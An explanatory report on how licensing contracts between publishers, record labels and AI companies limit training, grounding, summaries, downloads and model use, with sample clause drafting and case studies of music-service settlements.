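# How Content Licensing Contracts Restrict What AI Systems May Do with Published Work

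## What a content licence controls when AI is the user

A content licensing contract lets one party use published work that another owns or controls, such as newspaper articles, photographs or users' posts on a website, on stated terms and usually for money. Newspapers and wire services have signed such contracts for generations. AI companies have become large buyers since 2023 because systems such as ChatGPT depend on enormous amounts of text, images and sound. In July 2023 the Associated Press agreed to license part of its archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 deals between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Rob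 Kelly, 2026) counts only announced or reported deals and had found 91 by June 2026. It also repeats a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there are 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, which outsiders cannot check.

Besides the fee, publishers have reason to want contracts because AI answers use their content and often don't send readers to their sites. For years search engines copied a little of each page and sent readers back in exchange. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the licensing non-profit Really Simple Licensing, described this arrangement to the Reuters Institute as the internet's "implied contract". In the institute's research, only a third of users say they consistently click the source links in AI search answers, and 28% say they rarely or never do.

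### One article, several uses

An AI company could use a paywalled newspaper investigation in several ways, and a contract can allow some of them while forbidding others.

The company first copies the article, either by downloading it with a crawler (a program that fetches web pages) or by receiving it as a file from the newspaper. Engineers convert it to other formats, delete the "Read more" lines and share counters (sometimes losing the byline too), and add the rest to a dataset with millions of other documents. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, which the U.S. Copyright Office released in pre-publication form in May 2025, treats these steps as reproduction even if the company later deletes the dataset. Major developers often keep their datasets for future projects.

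*Training* means using a body of content to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. A language model produces probabilities for the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). During training, software runs the investigation through the model, compares the prediction at each position with the word the reporter wrote, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable next time. It then repeats the process with the next batch of documents. Afterwards, the article's influence is spread across billions of weights and is hard to remove.

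A single work usually has only a faint influence on a model trained on it, but models memorise some passages almost whole. Researchers cited by the Copyright Office tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After the first word, the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. AI companies call such memorisation a rare bug, and Meta cited a study that found a rate of about one percent. The Office replied that one percent may not be trivial at this scale; the dataset in that study held over 200 million documents.

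*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen body of material, for instance to make a model better at summarising court reports. A clause about "training" needs careful drafting, since the Office found that the industry's labels do not show who used which data, or why. The effects of training can also pass from one company's model to another's. Meta released the weights of Llama 3, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models, which therefore started with whatever Llama 3 had absorbed from any article.

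In *grounding*, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches the article when a user asks about the subject of the investigation, adds the text to the user's question and has the model write an answer from it. The model doesn't need to be trained on the article. Some companies fetch text from a database of copied articles and others use a search engine, but both methods involve copying. Anthropic's assistant Claude, for example, can run several searches when asked which drama won at the 2024 Emmys, then answer from the full text of stories by CBS, Billboard and others.

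The user may receive a summary, a translation, a quotation or a paraphrase that is almost a quotation. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, defends unlicensed training but thinks grounding produces enough quotation and close paraphrase to make a case for licensing it. *Generative augmentation* is the related act of adding AI-written summaries, answers, translations or remixes to content that someone else licensed or supplied. A news database can do this without training a model, for example by putting a machine-written digest above a newspaper's story.

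A chat system may also keep the retrieved article in its record of the conversation. Publishers suing the AI company Cohere allege that users of its developer interface could read the full text of retrieved articles in a view named "Under the Hood". The answer may go to another company's product, or to an agent, a system that searches, copies and acts over many steps with little supervision. A *downstream user* is anyone who receives the article, or something made from it, from the licensee rather than from the newspaper.

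The difference between training and grounding matters most when a contract ends. A newspaper that stops delivering its stories cuts off grounding on anything new, but this doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on its work. Kelly counts 2 deals involving live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and he projects 34 for 2026. He attributes the growth to buyers wanting fresh text more than archives. His spreadsheet covers only public deals, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. As these deals become more common, publishers have more to withhold.

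### Licences, covenants and access deals

A *licence* is permission to do something the owner could otherwise stop, subject to conditions and normally an end date. A *covenant not to sue* is a promise never to bring a claim. Chris Castle of Music Tech Policy compares a licence to lending out a house key, and a covenant to a written promise never to ring the police about the person inside (*How to Spot a "Covenant Not to Sue" Censorship Trap*, Hypebot, 2026).

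The legal distinction between a licence and a covenant not to sue is less clear, since American courts tend to treat an ordinary non-exclusive licence as a waiver of the right to sue. Castle is mainly concerned with the scope and duration of the covenants he warns musicians about, which outlast the contract, protect the AI company's users as well as the company, and can cover claims such as defamation. A rightsholder who signs one keeps the royalty but loses any say over what happens after the contract ends.

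An *access deal* sells a way to get the content: a login, a feed, a fast connection. The clearest example is Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service of the foundation behind Wikipedia. Its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (January 2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. Everything the service delivers already carries a free licence, so customers pay for delivery: the latest version of an article on request, a downloadable file of each language edition, updated hourly, or a live stream of changes. Frank Landymore's *After Being Pillaged By AI Companies, Wikipedia Signs Deal to Get Paid* nonetheless calls these contracts "licensing deals" and "training deals".

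Sag argues that much of the announced market is closer to Wikimedia's case than the headlines suggest. Reddit does not own its users' posts. Users give it a broad non-exclusive licence that lets it license the posts to others for AI training, but a non-exclusive licensee cannot sue for infringement. So Google and OpenAI are not paying Reddit to avoid a copyright suit from it. In his reading, OpenAI's deals with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer amount to a fee for paywalled content plus a licence to show summaries in ChatGPT. Access is worth money by itself because scraping programs break when a site changes its layout, and an approved route removes the risk that the site will sue over its terms of service.

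The argument is a good corrective, though it can go too far. Reddit can pass on its users' permission, which is a kind of copyright licence. Sag accepts that some deals concern permission to train, and Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (2025) says such agreements typically allow training. The labels given to deals are little help in separating permission from access. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists News Corp's contract under "access licensing", but the same heading covers a $10 million deal for songs pre-cleared for AI training and a $200 million deal for anonymised patient data. Because most of the contracts are confidential, outsiders often cannot tell how much of a fee pays for permission and how much pays for the data feed.

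### What copyright leaves open, and how a contract reaches it

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights to reproduce, distribute, perform, display and adapt it, and the owner can enforce those rights against anyone. In a news article, they cover the wording but not the facts. In the United States, copying a whole article into a training set or a retrieval database is infringement on its face, unless the copier has a licence or a defence.

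The main defence is fair use. Courts decide it case by case, weighing the purpose and character of the use (including whether it is commercial), the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market or value. The copier carries the burden of proof. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026, and much of that litigation is about whether training is fair use.

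The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains exceptions for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Research organisations may mine works to which they have lawful access. Others, including companies, may do so unless the owner has opted out, which for online content requires a machine-readable reservation. The directive also tells member states not to provide compensation for mining under these exceptions, a passage that a law review article, *Generative AI*, quotes in discussing how developers might get their data. If the exceptions cover the training of generative models, which some rightsholders dispute, a publisher that wants companies to pay for training on its work has to opt out first. Danish publishers, whose suit against OpenAI became public in February 2026, allege that the company gave them no way to opt out until at least the summer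 of 2023.

A contract can restrict the use of material that copyright does not protect. American lawyers usually start from the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had compiled some 3,000 telephone directories into a database and charged more for commercial use than for personal use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and wanted to use the listings commercially without paying the higher price. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the software had displayed a licence and would not run until he accepted it, and the appeals court held him to its terms.

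The court reasoned that copyright binds everyone, while a contract generally binds only its parties. So a stranger who found the disc in the street could use the phone numbers however he liked. But a law student with a cheap educational subscription to the LEXIS database could not resell that access to a law firm, even though the documents in it were in the public domain.

The same logic applies to the newspaper investigation. An AI summary that takes only the facts may not infringe copyright, and fair use may excuse the training, but a company that promised not to summarise or train has still broken its promise. However, the Seventh Circuit declined to say that every contract survives federal copyright law, courts disagree about which ones do, and some countries void terms that prohibit uses the law allows.

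EU law reached a similar result in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a website that compared air fares, using data from the airline Ryanair. The EU's database directive protects certain rights of users against contract terms, but the Court of Justice held that the directive does not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the special database right protects. The owner of such a database may therefore restrict its use by contract, subject to national law, and can end up freer to impose terms than the owner of a protected one.

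PR Aviation had ticked a box to accept Ryanair's conditions. The law firm Elvinger Hoss pointed out that the conditions would not have applied to someone who took the same fares from the comparison site, because that person would not have agreed to them. Under the rule lawyers call *privity*, a contract generally binds only its parties. A publisher can therefore forbid far more by contract than by copyright, but the restrictions bind far fewer people.

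### Four instruments and whom they bind

Restrictions on AI use appear mostly in four kinds of contract. One is the *negotiated publisher deal*, which binds only the two companies that bargain over its text. When Gannett, the American newspaper group, licensed *USA Today* and more than 200 local papers to Perplexity in July 2025, Perplexity took on obligations, but the people who use its browser did not. They encounter the contract's limits only through how the product works.

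*Syndication* means supplying content to other outlets or services for republication. According to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing for Creative Works*, Dow Jones's news database, Factiva, has agreements with about 4,000 publishers from over 160 countries for its AI summaries. Each agreement binds only the publisher and Factiva, so the publisher's limits apply to a subscriber, such as a bank, only if Factiva includes them in its own contract with that subscriber. A clause that requires Factiva to do this is called a *flow-down clause*.

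An *API licence* sets the terms on which outside software may fetch a platform's data through a controlled interface. It binds the developer who signs up for a key, which the platform can revoke. *Website terms of service* are conditions that a site publishes without negotiation, relying on visitors having accepted them. Acceptance is easy to show when someone ticked a box, but much harder to show for a crawler that never encountered one.

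Legal writers call this *private ordering*, meaning that parties settle by agreement what a legislature might otherwise settle for them. *Private governance* is the bigger claim that such rules steer the conduct of people who never agreed to them, much as regulation would. A content licence could have this effect even though privity generally limits a contract's obligations to its parties. If a publisher's contract confined an AI company to two-sentence summaries with a link, every user of the product would be limited to those summaries too.

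A market for licences counts against a fair use defence, because unlicensed copying then deprives the owner of a fee. Lemley and Noti-Victor, both law professors, therefore argue that each deal a large AI company signs makes it harder for rivals without deals to defend unpaid use. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, so his clients would gain if judges discounted such deals. Shishene Jing, in *Fears of "Anticompetitive Acquiescence" in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, responds that owners have little incentive to sue small startups with no cash, whatever the precedent.

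It is unclear whether a contract between two firms can shape what third parties and the public receive from AI, since those people have no rights under it and the two firms can agree to change it at any time.

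## The clauses in publisher deals and what they allow

Publishers and AI companies keep nearly all of their big contracts secret, so outsiders piece the terms together from press releases, earnings calls, leaks to reporters and the drafting advice that law firms publish. One of the fuller drafting guides is the *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025), from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Even this guide relies on press reports for the terms of the News Corp deal.

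When the book publisher HarperCollins licensed titles for AI training in November 2024, its statement said the deal covered "select nonfiction backlist titles" (older books still in print), let authors choose whether to opt in, and included guardrails on output. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) cited a source for the three-year term, and other reports gave the numbers in the guardrails. HarperCollins didn't name the buyer, but *HarperCollins, Microsoft AI deal sets first public price for training data* identifies it as Microsoft.

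### Counting the deals

Counts of AI licensing deals range from about 40 to about 280. Jurcys and Fenwick report the highest count, for April 2026. The consultancy WPI Economics counted 274 deals across all creative sectors by early 2026 for the BPI, the British record labels' trade body, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries* (2026). Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who runs the newsletter Media & the Machine, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Woods's *AI licensing strategy for UK publishers* (2026) draws on 73 agreements publicly known in May, and Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 in late November.

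Much of the gap arises because Everything-PR tracks publishers, while Kelly also counts other kinds of deals. Of the 91 deals Kelly had listed in June, 48 were with news organisations, 16 were for music and audio, and 12 were for images and video.

People who compile lists of deals also disagree about what counts as one. Kelly's list ranges from an early arrangement between *The New York Times* and Google to Yelp's contract with OpenAI, which puts a request-a-quote button in the answer. The Copyright Alliance's list includes partnerships, text-mining licences and collective licences. Google's first AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, did not mention licensing, as Tobitt (2026) points out in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, so each compiler has to decide whether to include them. Reema Selhi, a witness before a UK Parliament committee, argued that the agreements with image banks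 and publishers are content deals and shouldn't be called copyright licences. Lists based on announcements also omit private deals.

Some of the people who publish these counts also have a reason to want them high. Jessica Sänger of the German Publishers and Booksellers Association said in Publishers Weekly's *A Delicate Balance* (2025) that good licensing helps persuade policymakers that a market exists and that they shouldn't remove it with broad copyright exceptions.

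According to Kelly, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, he estimated that training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. Some of the apparent fall may come from the change in measure, since a deal can include training without emphasising it. In June he had projected 36 new deals for 2026, 34 of them with live access or attribution. If both estimates are about right, many new deals combine live access and training.

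It is also unclear whether the market is still growing. In June, Kelly thought it was, but by late October Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thought the big agreements were slowing down. However, Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported on 30 November that Meta had since signed a multi-year licence with Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*.

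Book and journal publishers have been licensing machine use for longer. STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* summarises a March 2026 report by the Publishers Association, the British trade body for these publishers. According to the report, its members had licensed text and data mining for over a decade, training deals had emerged by 2023, and grounding had become a meaningful and growing segment. The association expected the number of publishers active in licensing to almost double during the year, with all the major academic publishers taking part. *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, accepts this as evidence of an established market but suggests that uncertainty about the government's plans may be stifling it.

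Book publishers, unlike most newspapers, usually need the author's permission to license work for AI training. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* explains that in a typical trade contract the author keeps every right except publication in book and excerpt form. HarperCollins asked for permission through a separate addendum for each author, but some academic presses licensed books without asking.

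### Permitted and prohibited uses

A *field-of-use restriction* is a clause that lets the licensee use content only for named purposes. IAB splits the grant into separate permissions to analyse the content, to copy and show it, to combine it with other material, and to prepare derivative works (new works based on it). A publisher can sell some of these and withhold the rest. For example, it might forbid training but let the company fetch articles and blend them with other sources in one summary.

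*The Washington Post*'s deal with OpenAI may be a licence of this kind. According to its April 2025 announcement, ChatGPT "will display summaries, quotes, and links to original reporting" when users ask relevant questions. Digiday noticed that this wording dropped the explicit language about training data in OpenAI's earlier deals with Axel Springer and *Time*. *The Guardian*'s announcement also left out training, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. But a press release can omit a right that the contract grants, so neither announcement proves that OpenAI didn't get training rights.

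In May 2025, *The New York Times* and Amazon announced a multi-year deal that allows Amazon to show summaries and short excerpts of *Times* content in real time in products such as its Alexa voice assistant. Amazon may also train its own models on that content.

Looser descriptions are common. Tobitt reports that Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, licensed its content for Amazon's Nova model and for Alexa, and that News Corp let Meta use its content in Meta's AI products. If a contract's wording were no more precise than "use in AI products", the buyer could train on the articles, ground answers in them, or both, and defend either use as within the plain meaning of the words.

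Lawyers at the American firm Proskauer (2025) advise publishers and buyers to name each use separately, including pre-training, fine-tuning, RAG, prompts, outputs, weights and derived data. They were responding to *Fastcase v. Alexi*, a lawsuit over a 2021 licence for "internal research purposes" that predates ChatGPT. They also want contracts to separate generative AI from older machine learning, which only sorts material or finds patterns in it. For example, a newspaper might be willing to let a bank train a program to sort its stories by industry. If the licence permits "machine learning" in general, the bank could argue that it covers a chatbot, but a general ban would rule out the sorting program.

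A contract protects a publisher better if it forbids a use than if it leaves the use out. Licences usually reserve to the owner all rights that they don't grant, but an AI company could still argue that training is fair use and needs no licence. An express promise not to train also gives the publisher a claim for breach of contract.

Google, by contrast, has reportedly sought broad permission. In June 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that publishers who joined a pilot of AI-written article overviews in Google News and Google's Gemini chatbot were also being asked for broad rights over their content. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026), those rights could include AI training. Publishers who stayed out would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end that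 programme. The report relied on one unnamed source. Google's spokesperson replied that the company was expanding its partnerships and working with a wide range of publishers.

In October, MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported that Google acknowledged paying the publishers in its licensing programme to supply articles, which it uses "to develop new AI features". Like "use", "develop" is ambiguous, because an engineer can develop a summary feature by writing software that fetches articles or by fine-tuning a model on them.

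In a separate pilot, Google pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to AI answers, and publishers can opt out at any time, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. The pilot includes about 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. The right to opt out is valuable when the company has to fetch a publisher's pages afresh for its answers.

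Some publishers now want shared definitions so that they don't each have to win these arguments alone. *The New York Times* joined SPUR, a coalition seeking common standards for AI licences, in October 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

### Archives and live feeds

A contract also has to specify which works the AI company gets and when. Wiley, the academic publisher, sold one AI company a single batch of previously published academic and professional books for training. The New Publishing Standard reports that Wiley's AI deals typically cover titles at least three years old, for a limited time. The company has to make another deal if it wants new books.

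Reuters appears to have made at least one sale for a one-off payment. The finance chief of its parent company described revenue from AI licensing as "transactional", which suggests payments of this kind. Reuters's deal with Meta has been publicly described only as "multi-year", so the finance chief may have been referring to a different contract.

Publishers also exclude whole brands from deals. News Corp left Factiva and HarperCollins out of its OpenAI deal, according to Media and the Machine. This made commercial sense, since Factiva runs its own licensing business and HarperCollins signed a separate AI deal about six months later.

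The difference between an archive license and a feed license can disappear if the contract lacks a cut-off date or a limit on storage. If a newspaper licenses "the archive" without a cut-off date, each day's articles become part of it, and the AI company gets a feed that runs a day late. If a newspaper licenses a feed for five years without limiting storage, the company ends up with a five-year archive it didn't pay for. A cut-off date prevents the first problem, and a requirement to delete articles after a set period, such as thirty days, largely prevents the second.

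A publisher that sends the AI company files or opens an API can see what it has handed over. If it lets the company's crawler collect the articles, IAB wants the contract to set out the crawler's methods and limits. Otherwise the crawler may collect material the publisher never meant to license, such as readers' comments or wire photographs that belong to someone else.

### Length, credit and links

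Publishers limit the length of AI output so that it can't replace the original. The best-known example is the HarperCollins deal, which the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) describes in the most detail, based on news reports and a conversation with the head of HarperCollins Australia. The AI company must limit its model's output to 200 consecutive words "and/or" five percent of a book's text across a user's session. It must also forbid its commercial users to infringe copyright in the books, monitor for infringement, avoid an agreed list of pirate sites, and deal promptly with breaches once it learns of them.

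Five percent of an 80,000-word book is 4,000 words, so a user could collect the whole book in twenty sessions if the model could reproduce it. The Society saw this loophole at once and asked what would stop a user from exploiting it. In practice the danger is smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because a model rarely memorises a whole book from training. The same cap would be much more dangerous in a grounding deal, because the system would have access to the text when it answers.

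The "and/or" is also ambiguous. If the company must respect both limits, a session can't exceed 4,000 words, but if it can choose which to follow, it may output 200 words at a time without limit. The reports may have misstated a clearer clause. Neither reading prevents a paraphrase, which can convey a nonfiction book's whole argument without using 200 consecutive words of the original.

Credit and links are meant to send readers back to the publisher and protect its name. IAB sees a trade-off between prominent links and the fee, because the AI company pays partly to make up for lost visits, and such links may bring some of those visits back. It suggests that contracts specify how the company shows the publisher's name and trademarks. It also recommends giving the publisher a right to withdraw its name, so that a newspaper can keep its logo from appearing beside invented quotations.

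A clause that requires only "attribution" can be nearly worthless, because a publisher's name in a collapsed list of twelve sources satisfies it. According to Media and the Machine, credit is simple when one publisher's article answers the question but harder when the answer blends several, since it is unclear whether all of them should get a link or only the one that supplied most of the facts. Because few users click source links, some publishers also want usage reports, dashboards and logs of the prompts that brought up their work, so that they can check the credit and bill for the use.

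### Competing products, derived data and later technologies

Publishers fear that a licensee will use their work to build a product that replaces them. In a Frankfurt Book Fair discussion that Publishers Weekly covered, this worry was greatest for educational publishing and for companion apps, which answer questions about a book. HarperCollins has itself experimented with companion chatbots.

A ban on competing products is hard to draft. The 2021 licence in the Fastcase dispute, which is now in court, forbids use "for any purpose which is competitive with Fastcase". Almost any chatbot that answers questions about the news competes with a newspaper, so a ban this broad in a newspaper's licence would forbid the product being licensed, and a court is unlikely to read it that way. A narrow ban on "news services" would miss the chatbot, because its owner would call it a general assistant. The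 practical choice is to describe the forbidden product by what it does, for example a study guide to a named textbook.

*Derived data* is whatever the company makes from the articles as it uses them, including summaries, topic labels, question-and-answer pairs for training, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a search system find passages by meaning. Publishers traditionally want to own or control derived works. Proskauer observes that this conflicts with generative AI, where making derivative works is usually the whole reason for the licence. A ban on "derivative works" may therefore cover the summaries a publisher meant to sell, while unlimited permission may cover translations, podcasts and an abridged edition.

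The company also has an interest in where the boundary falls, since IAB expects it to keep all rights in its models. If the contract doesn't define derived data, the company could delete the articles, keep the question-and-answer pairs it wrote from them, and train on those.

Clauses on later technologies determine who benefits from inventions that neither side foresaw. Buyers like the phrase "now known or later developed", but Proskauer warns that its position in the sentence matters. If a licence lets a buyer "store, summarise and display articles by any technology now known or later developed", a court might apply those last words to all three verbs or only to "display". Under the narrower reading, the buyer could show summaries on devices that don't exist yet but might have no right to store articles in a new kind of memory. Proskauer's lawyers suggest describing uses by function, because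 a list of today's technical terms will soon be out of date. A publisher would do well to add that any use not listed needs its consent.

### Exclusivity, term and the end of the deal

Most known deals are non-exclusive, so the publisher can license the same articles to the buyer's rivals. *The Atlantic*, for example, can also license its work through ProRata, a company that shares AI revenue with publishers. Publishers that sign early still risk selling too cheaply. The Associated Press reportedly has a most-favoured-nation clause, which lets it "reset" its OpenAI terms if another publisher gets better ones. Applying the clause requires comparing deals, which is difficult when the other contracts are secret and one publisher sells training rights while another sells links. A buyer could also try to avoid the clause by calling part of the other publisher's fee something else, such as software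 credits.

Reported contract lengths range from two years for the Associated Press to six for Shutterstock, the stock-photo company, both in deals with OpenAI listed in Media and the Machine. A short contract makes the buyer renegotiate sooner, which matters because AI products change every few months. News Corp signed a five-year deal in May 2024, so it will still be under contract in early 2029 unless one side ends it.

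Ending a training licence does not change the trained model, and IAB says only destroying the model would remove what it has learned. The Australian Society of Authors explains that under the HarperCollins deal, the AI company must renew after three years or stop using the books for training, fine-tuning or testing. The Society asks why the company would renew if each new model builds on the last.

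When a licensing deal ends, a company that has to delete its copies can't train later models on them, but one that only has to "cease use" can keep the files on a server, and the publisher has to trust it not to use them.

IAB cautions that an AI company may not be able to delete everything it collected and used for answers, even after a publisher shuts off a grounding feed. Copies could remain in search indexes, caches, backups and users' saved conversations. IAB advises writing only duties that the technology allows the company to perform. A clause requiring the company to "return all content" doesn't specify what it must do with a model. A workable clause might set a date after which no new training run may include the articles, and a later date for deleting the files and the index.

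### One clause and five features

Suppose a newspaper and an AI company agree on this invented clause, which is close to what many publishers say they want:

> The Licensee may display summaries of the Publisher's articles in its products, with links to the original articles.

The clause covers a **chat answer**, which is the use both sides had in mind. However, it sets no length limit, so 600 words on an 800-word article would still be a summary. It is also unclear how the clause applies to an answer that draws on six newspapers. The company could argue that it owes nobody a link because such an answer summarises a news event, not a particular article.

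An **audio briefing** may not count as "display", because American copyright law treats showing a copy of a work as displaying it and reciting the work as performing it. The newspaper might welcome that exclusion, or it might miss out on a product it wanted to be in. Listeners also can't click a link in a spoken sentence, but the company could put the link in a phone app and say that it had complied.

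The clause allows summaries without specifying a language, so the company has a good argument that it may publish a Spanish summary of an English article. The link takes Spanish readers to an English page, though, which is not much use to them. And if the newspaper has already sold exclusive Spanish rights to a paper in Madrid, the newspaper may have broken that contract by signing this one. The clause clearly does not cover a full translation, because that is not a summary.

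**Agent memory** is the hardest of the five. An AI agent reads an article about a supplier's debts while it researches a purchase. It saves two sentences, then uses them a month later to choose a different supplier. Nobody sees a summary, so the AI company has displayed nothing and owes no link, even though the article affected the purchase. The newspaper would argue that the clause permits only display, so storing the sentences needed permission. The company would reply that it can't summarise anything without storing text for some time, and the clause sets no time limit. Proskauer advises drafters to expressly address long-term memory and memory shared by several agents, where text read for one user can inform answers to many others.

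The clause does not mention fine-tuning. The company is therefore free to argue that it is fair use, as with any use the clause omits, although most readers would take the omission to mean that fine-tuning is prohibited. The company could also fine-tune a model on the summaries it wrote, which it may regard as its own.

A tighter version might read:

> The Licensee may store an article for up to 30 days, only to answer users' questions. Each answer may include up to 75 words about the article, as text or speech, in the article's own language, with the Publisher's name and a working link on screen. The Licensee may not use articles, or anything made from them, to train, fine-tune or test a model, or keep them in an agent's memory. Any other use, by any present or future technology, needs the Publisher's written consent.

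This settles the translation and the fine-tuning. Audio is allowed on a phone, but a smart speaker without a screen can't carry the newspaper unless the company negotiates. The word limit has the same weakness as the HarperCollins cap, because a user who asks five follow-up questions can get 375 words. The ban on keeping "anything made from" an article probably goes too far, since a user's saved chat contains a summary and an agent may read old chats. The company's lawyers would ask for an exception for answers users have already received. If the newspaper agreed, the agent's two sentences about the supplier might also qualify as an answer, and the company could keep them.

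## Music, film and image licences that shape the AI product

A newspaper's contract usually limits what an AI company does with the articles but leaves product design to the company. Record labels have gone further, using large music licences to influence whether users can download a song, which models the service runs and whose names it accepts in a request.

Most of these licences grew out of lawsuits. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two services that turn a typed description into a finished song. They alleged that both had trained on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both services the next month. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes such licences partly as a way to turn the targets of lawsuits into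 paying customers. The contracts are secret, so outsiders can't always tell whether a label demanded a change to the product or the AI company chose it.

### Keeping songs inside the service

On the day of its settlement with Universal, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they had made. Until then, they could use the files in videos or put them on Spotify. The two companies said AI songs would now stay "within a walled garden", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Users can make, play and share songs there but can't take them out. Universal Music Group (2025) said Udio was also paying compensation, and that new licences for recordings and compositions would bring in further revenue.

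Universal has an interest in this arrangement because AI songs on Spotify compete with its artists for listeners and royalties. If a song stays on Udio, Universal can share in whatever the song earns, and nobody has to trace copies around the internet.

Sanchez, who runs Udio, told users in *A New Era of Music* that losing downloads was "a significant sacrifice". He offered paying users 1,200 extra credits for making songs and a one-time bonus of 1,000 more. The credits were little use to someone who needed a file for a film soundtrack. After users complained on Reddit that Udio had betrayed them, the company opened a 48-hour window for downloads. Sanchez said Udio had "worked with partners" to offer it, which AI Musicpreneur takes as a sign that Universal approved the window.

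Warner settled with Udio three weeks after Universal did. Warner Music Group (2025) said that Udio would launch a licensed service in 2026, with models trained on "licensed and authorized music". Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that Udio bought digital rights management in July 2026. This software encrypts a stream so that only approved players can open it. Udio's users can't download songs, and the encryption makes it harder for them to save a stream instead, though anyone can still record a song from the speakers.

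Both Udio deals appear to remain in force, but users have waited a long time for the features Udio promised in exchange. Sanchez had said they would be able to remix favourite songs and create in the style of artists who gave permission. In September 2026, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) still described Universal's platform with Udio as in development. RGB.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off* reports, citing Udio's help centre, that downloads remained off.

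In September, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a new service with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, that will let fans remix and combine tracks from participating artists. According to ArtistDirect, the service will run separately from ElevenLabs' existing music generator and did not yet have a name or release date. ElevenLabs' existing customers therefore seem to lose nothing, whereas Udio had changed its whole service.

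### Download caps and retired models

Warner's deal with Suno set looser limits. According to the November 2025 announcement, carried by Barchart, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing ones. Only users with paid accounts would be able to download anything, and they would have a monthly download cap but could buy more.

Suno's download caps took effect on 3 September 2026. *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) sets them at 20 songs a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier subscribers. Free users get a lifetime total of seven trial downloads, although the Warner announcement had ruled out downloads for them. Either the two companies relaxed the condition or the contract always allowed a trial.

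Suno says the caps will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". Music Business Worldwide reports that some people had made songs in bulk and uploaded them to streaming services, in some cases collecting royalties on artificial plays. An artists' rights coalition called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory".

The download caps have large exceptions. Anyone can buy extra downloads, and Premier subscribers have no limit when they work in Suno Studio, the company's editing tool, so a spammer could presumably avoid the cap by paying for Premier. Suno's plans for audio watermarking and fingerprinting may do more against fraud, because streaming services could use them to recognise a Suno song however it left the site.

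Requiring a developer to replace its models is a more drastic condition. Ending a licence does not change an already trained model, but Warner got Suno to commit to retiring its old models. Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and began retiring all earlier ones. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026).

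But Suno still uses some of what it learned from the old models. It gives users two versions of each song and records which one they prefer, and Brody told Axios that v6 incorporates technical and preference lessons from earlier models (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). People formed those preferences while listening to songs from models that the labels say Suno trained unlawfully. Preference data isn't a copy of anyone's recording, so a label would struggle to object on copyright grounds. Suno has also announced that it is retiring the old models, but not that it will delete them, so the files could remain on its servers.

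Retiring a model does not settle claims over past training. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and in August 2026 they added a claim that it had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno admitted obtaining audio from YouTube for training but disputed the labels' right to bring the new claim.

The Warner deal was in force in September, since Suno launched v6 with Warner as a named partner. Users gained some useful features, such as changing one word of a lyric without remaking the song, but lost the old models and unlimited downloads. Suno says more than 100 million people have used its product, so the contract affects many people besides the two companies that signed it.

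### Names, voices and filters

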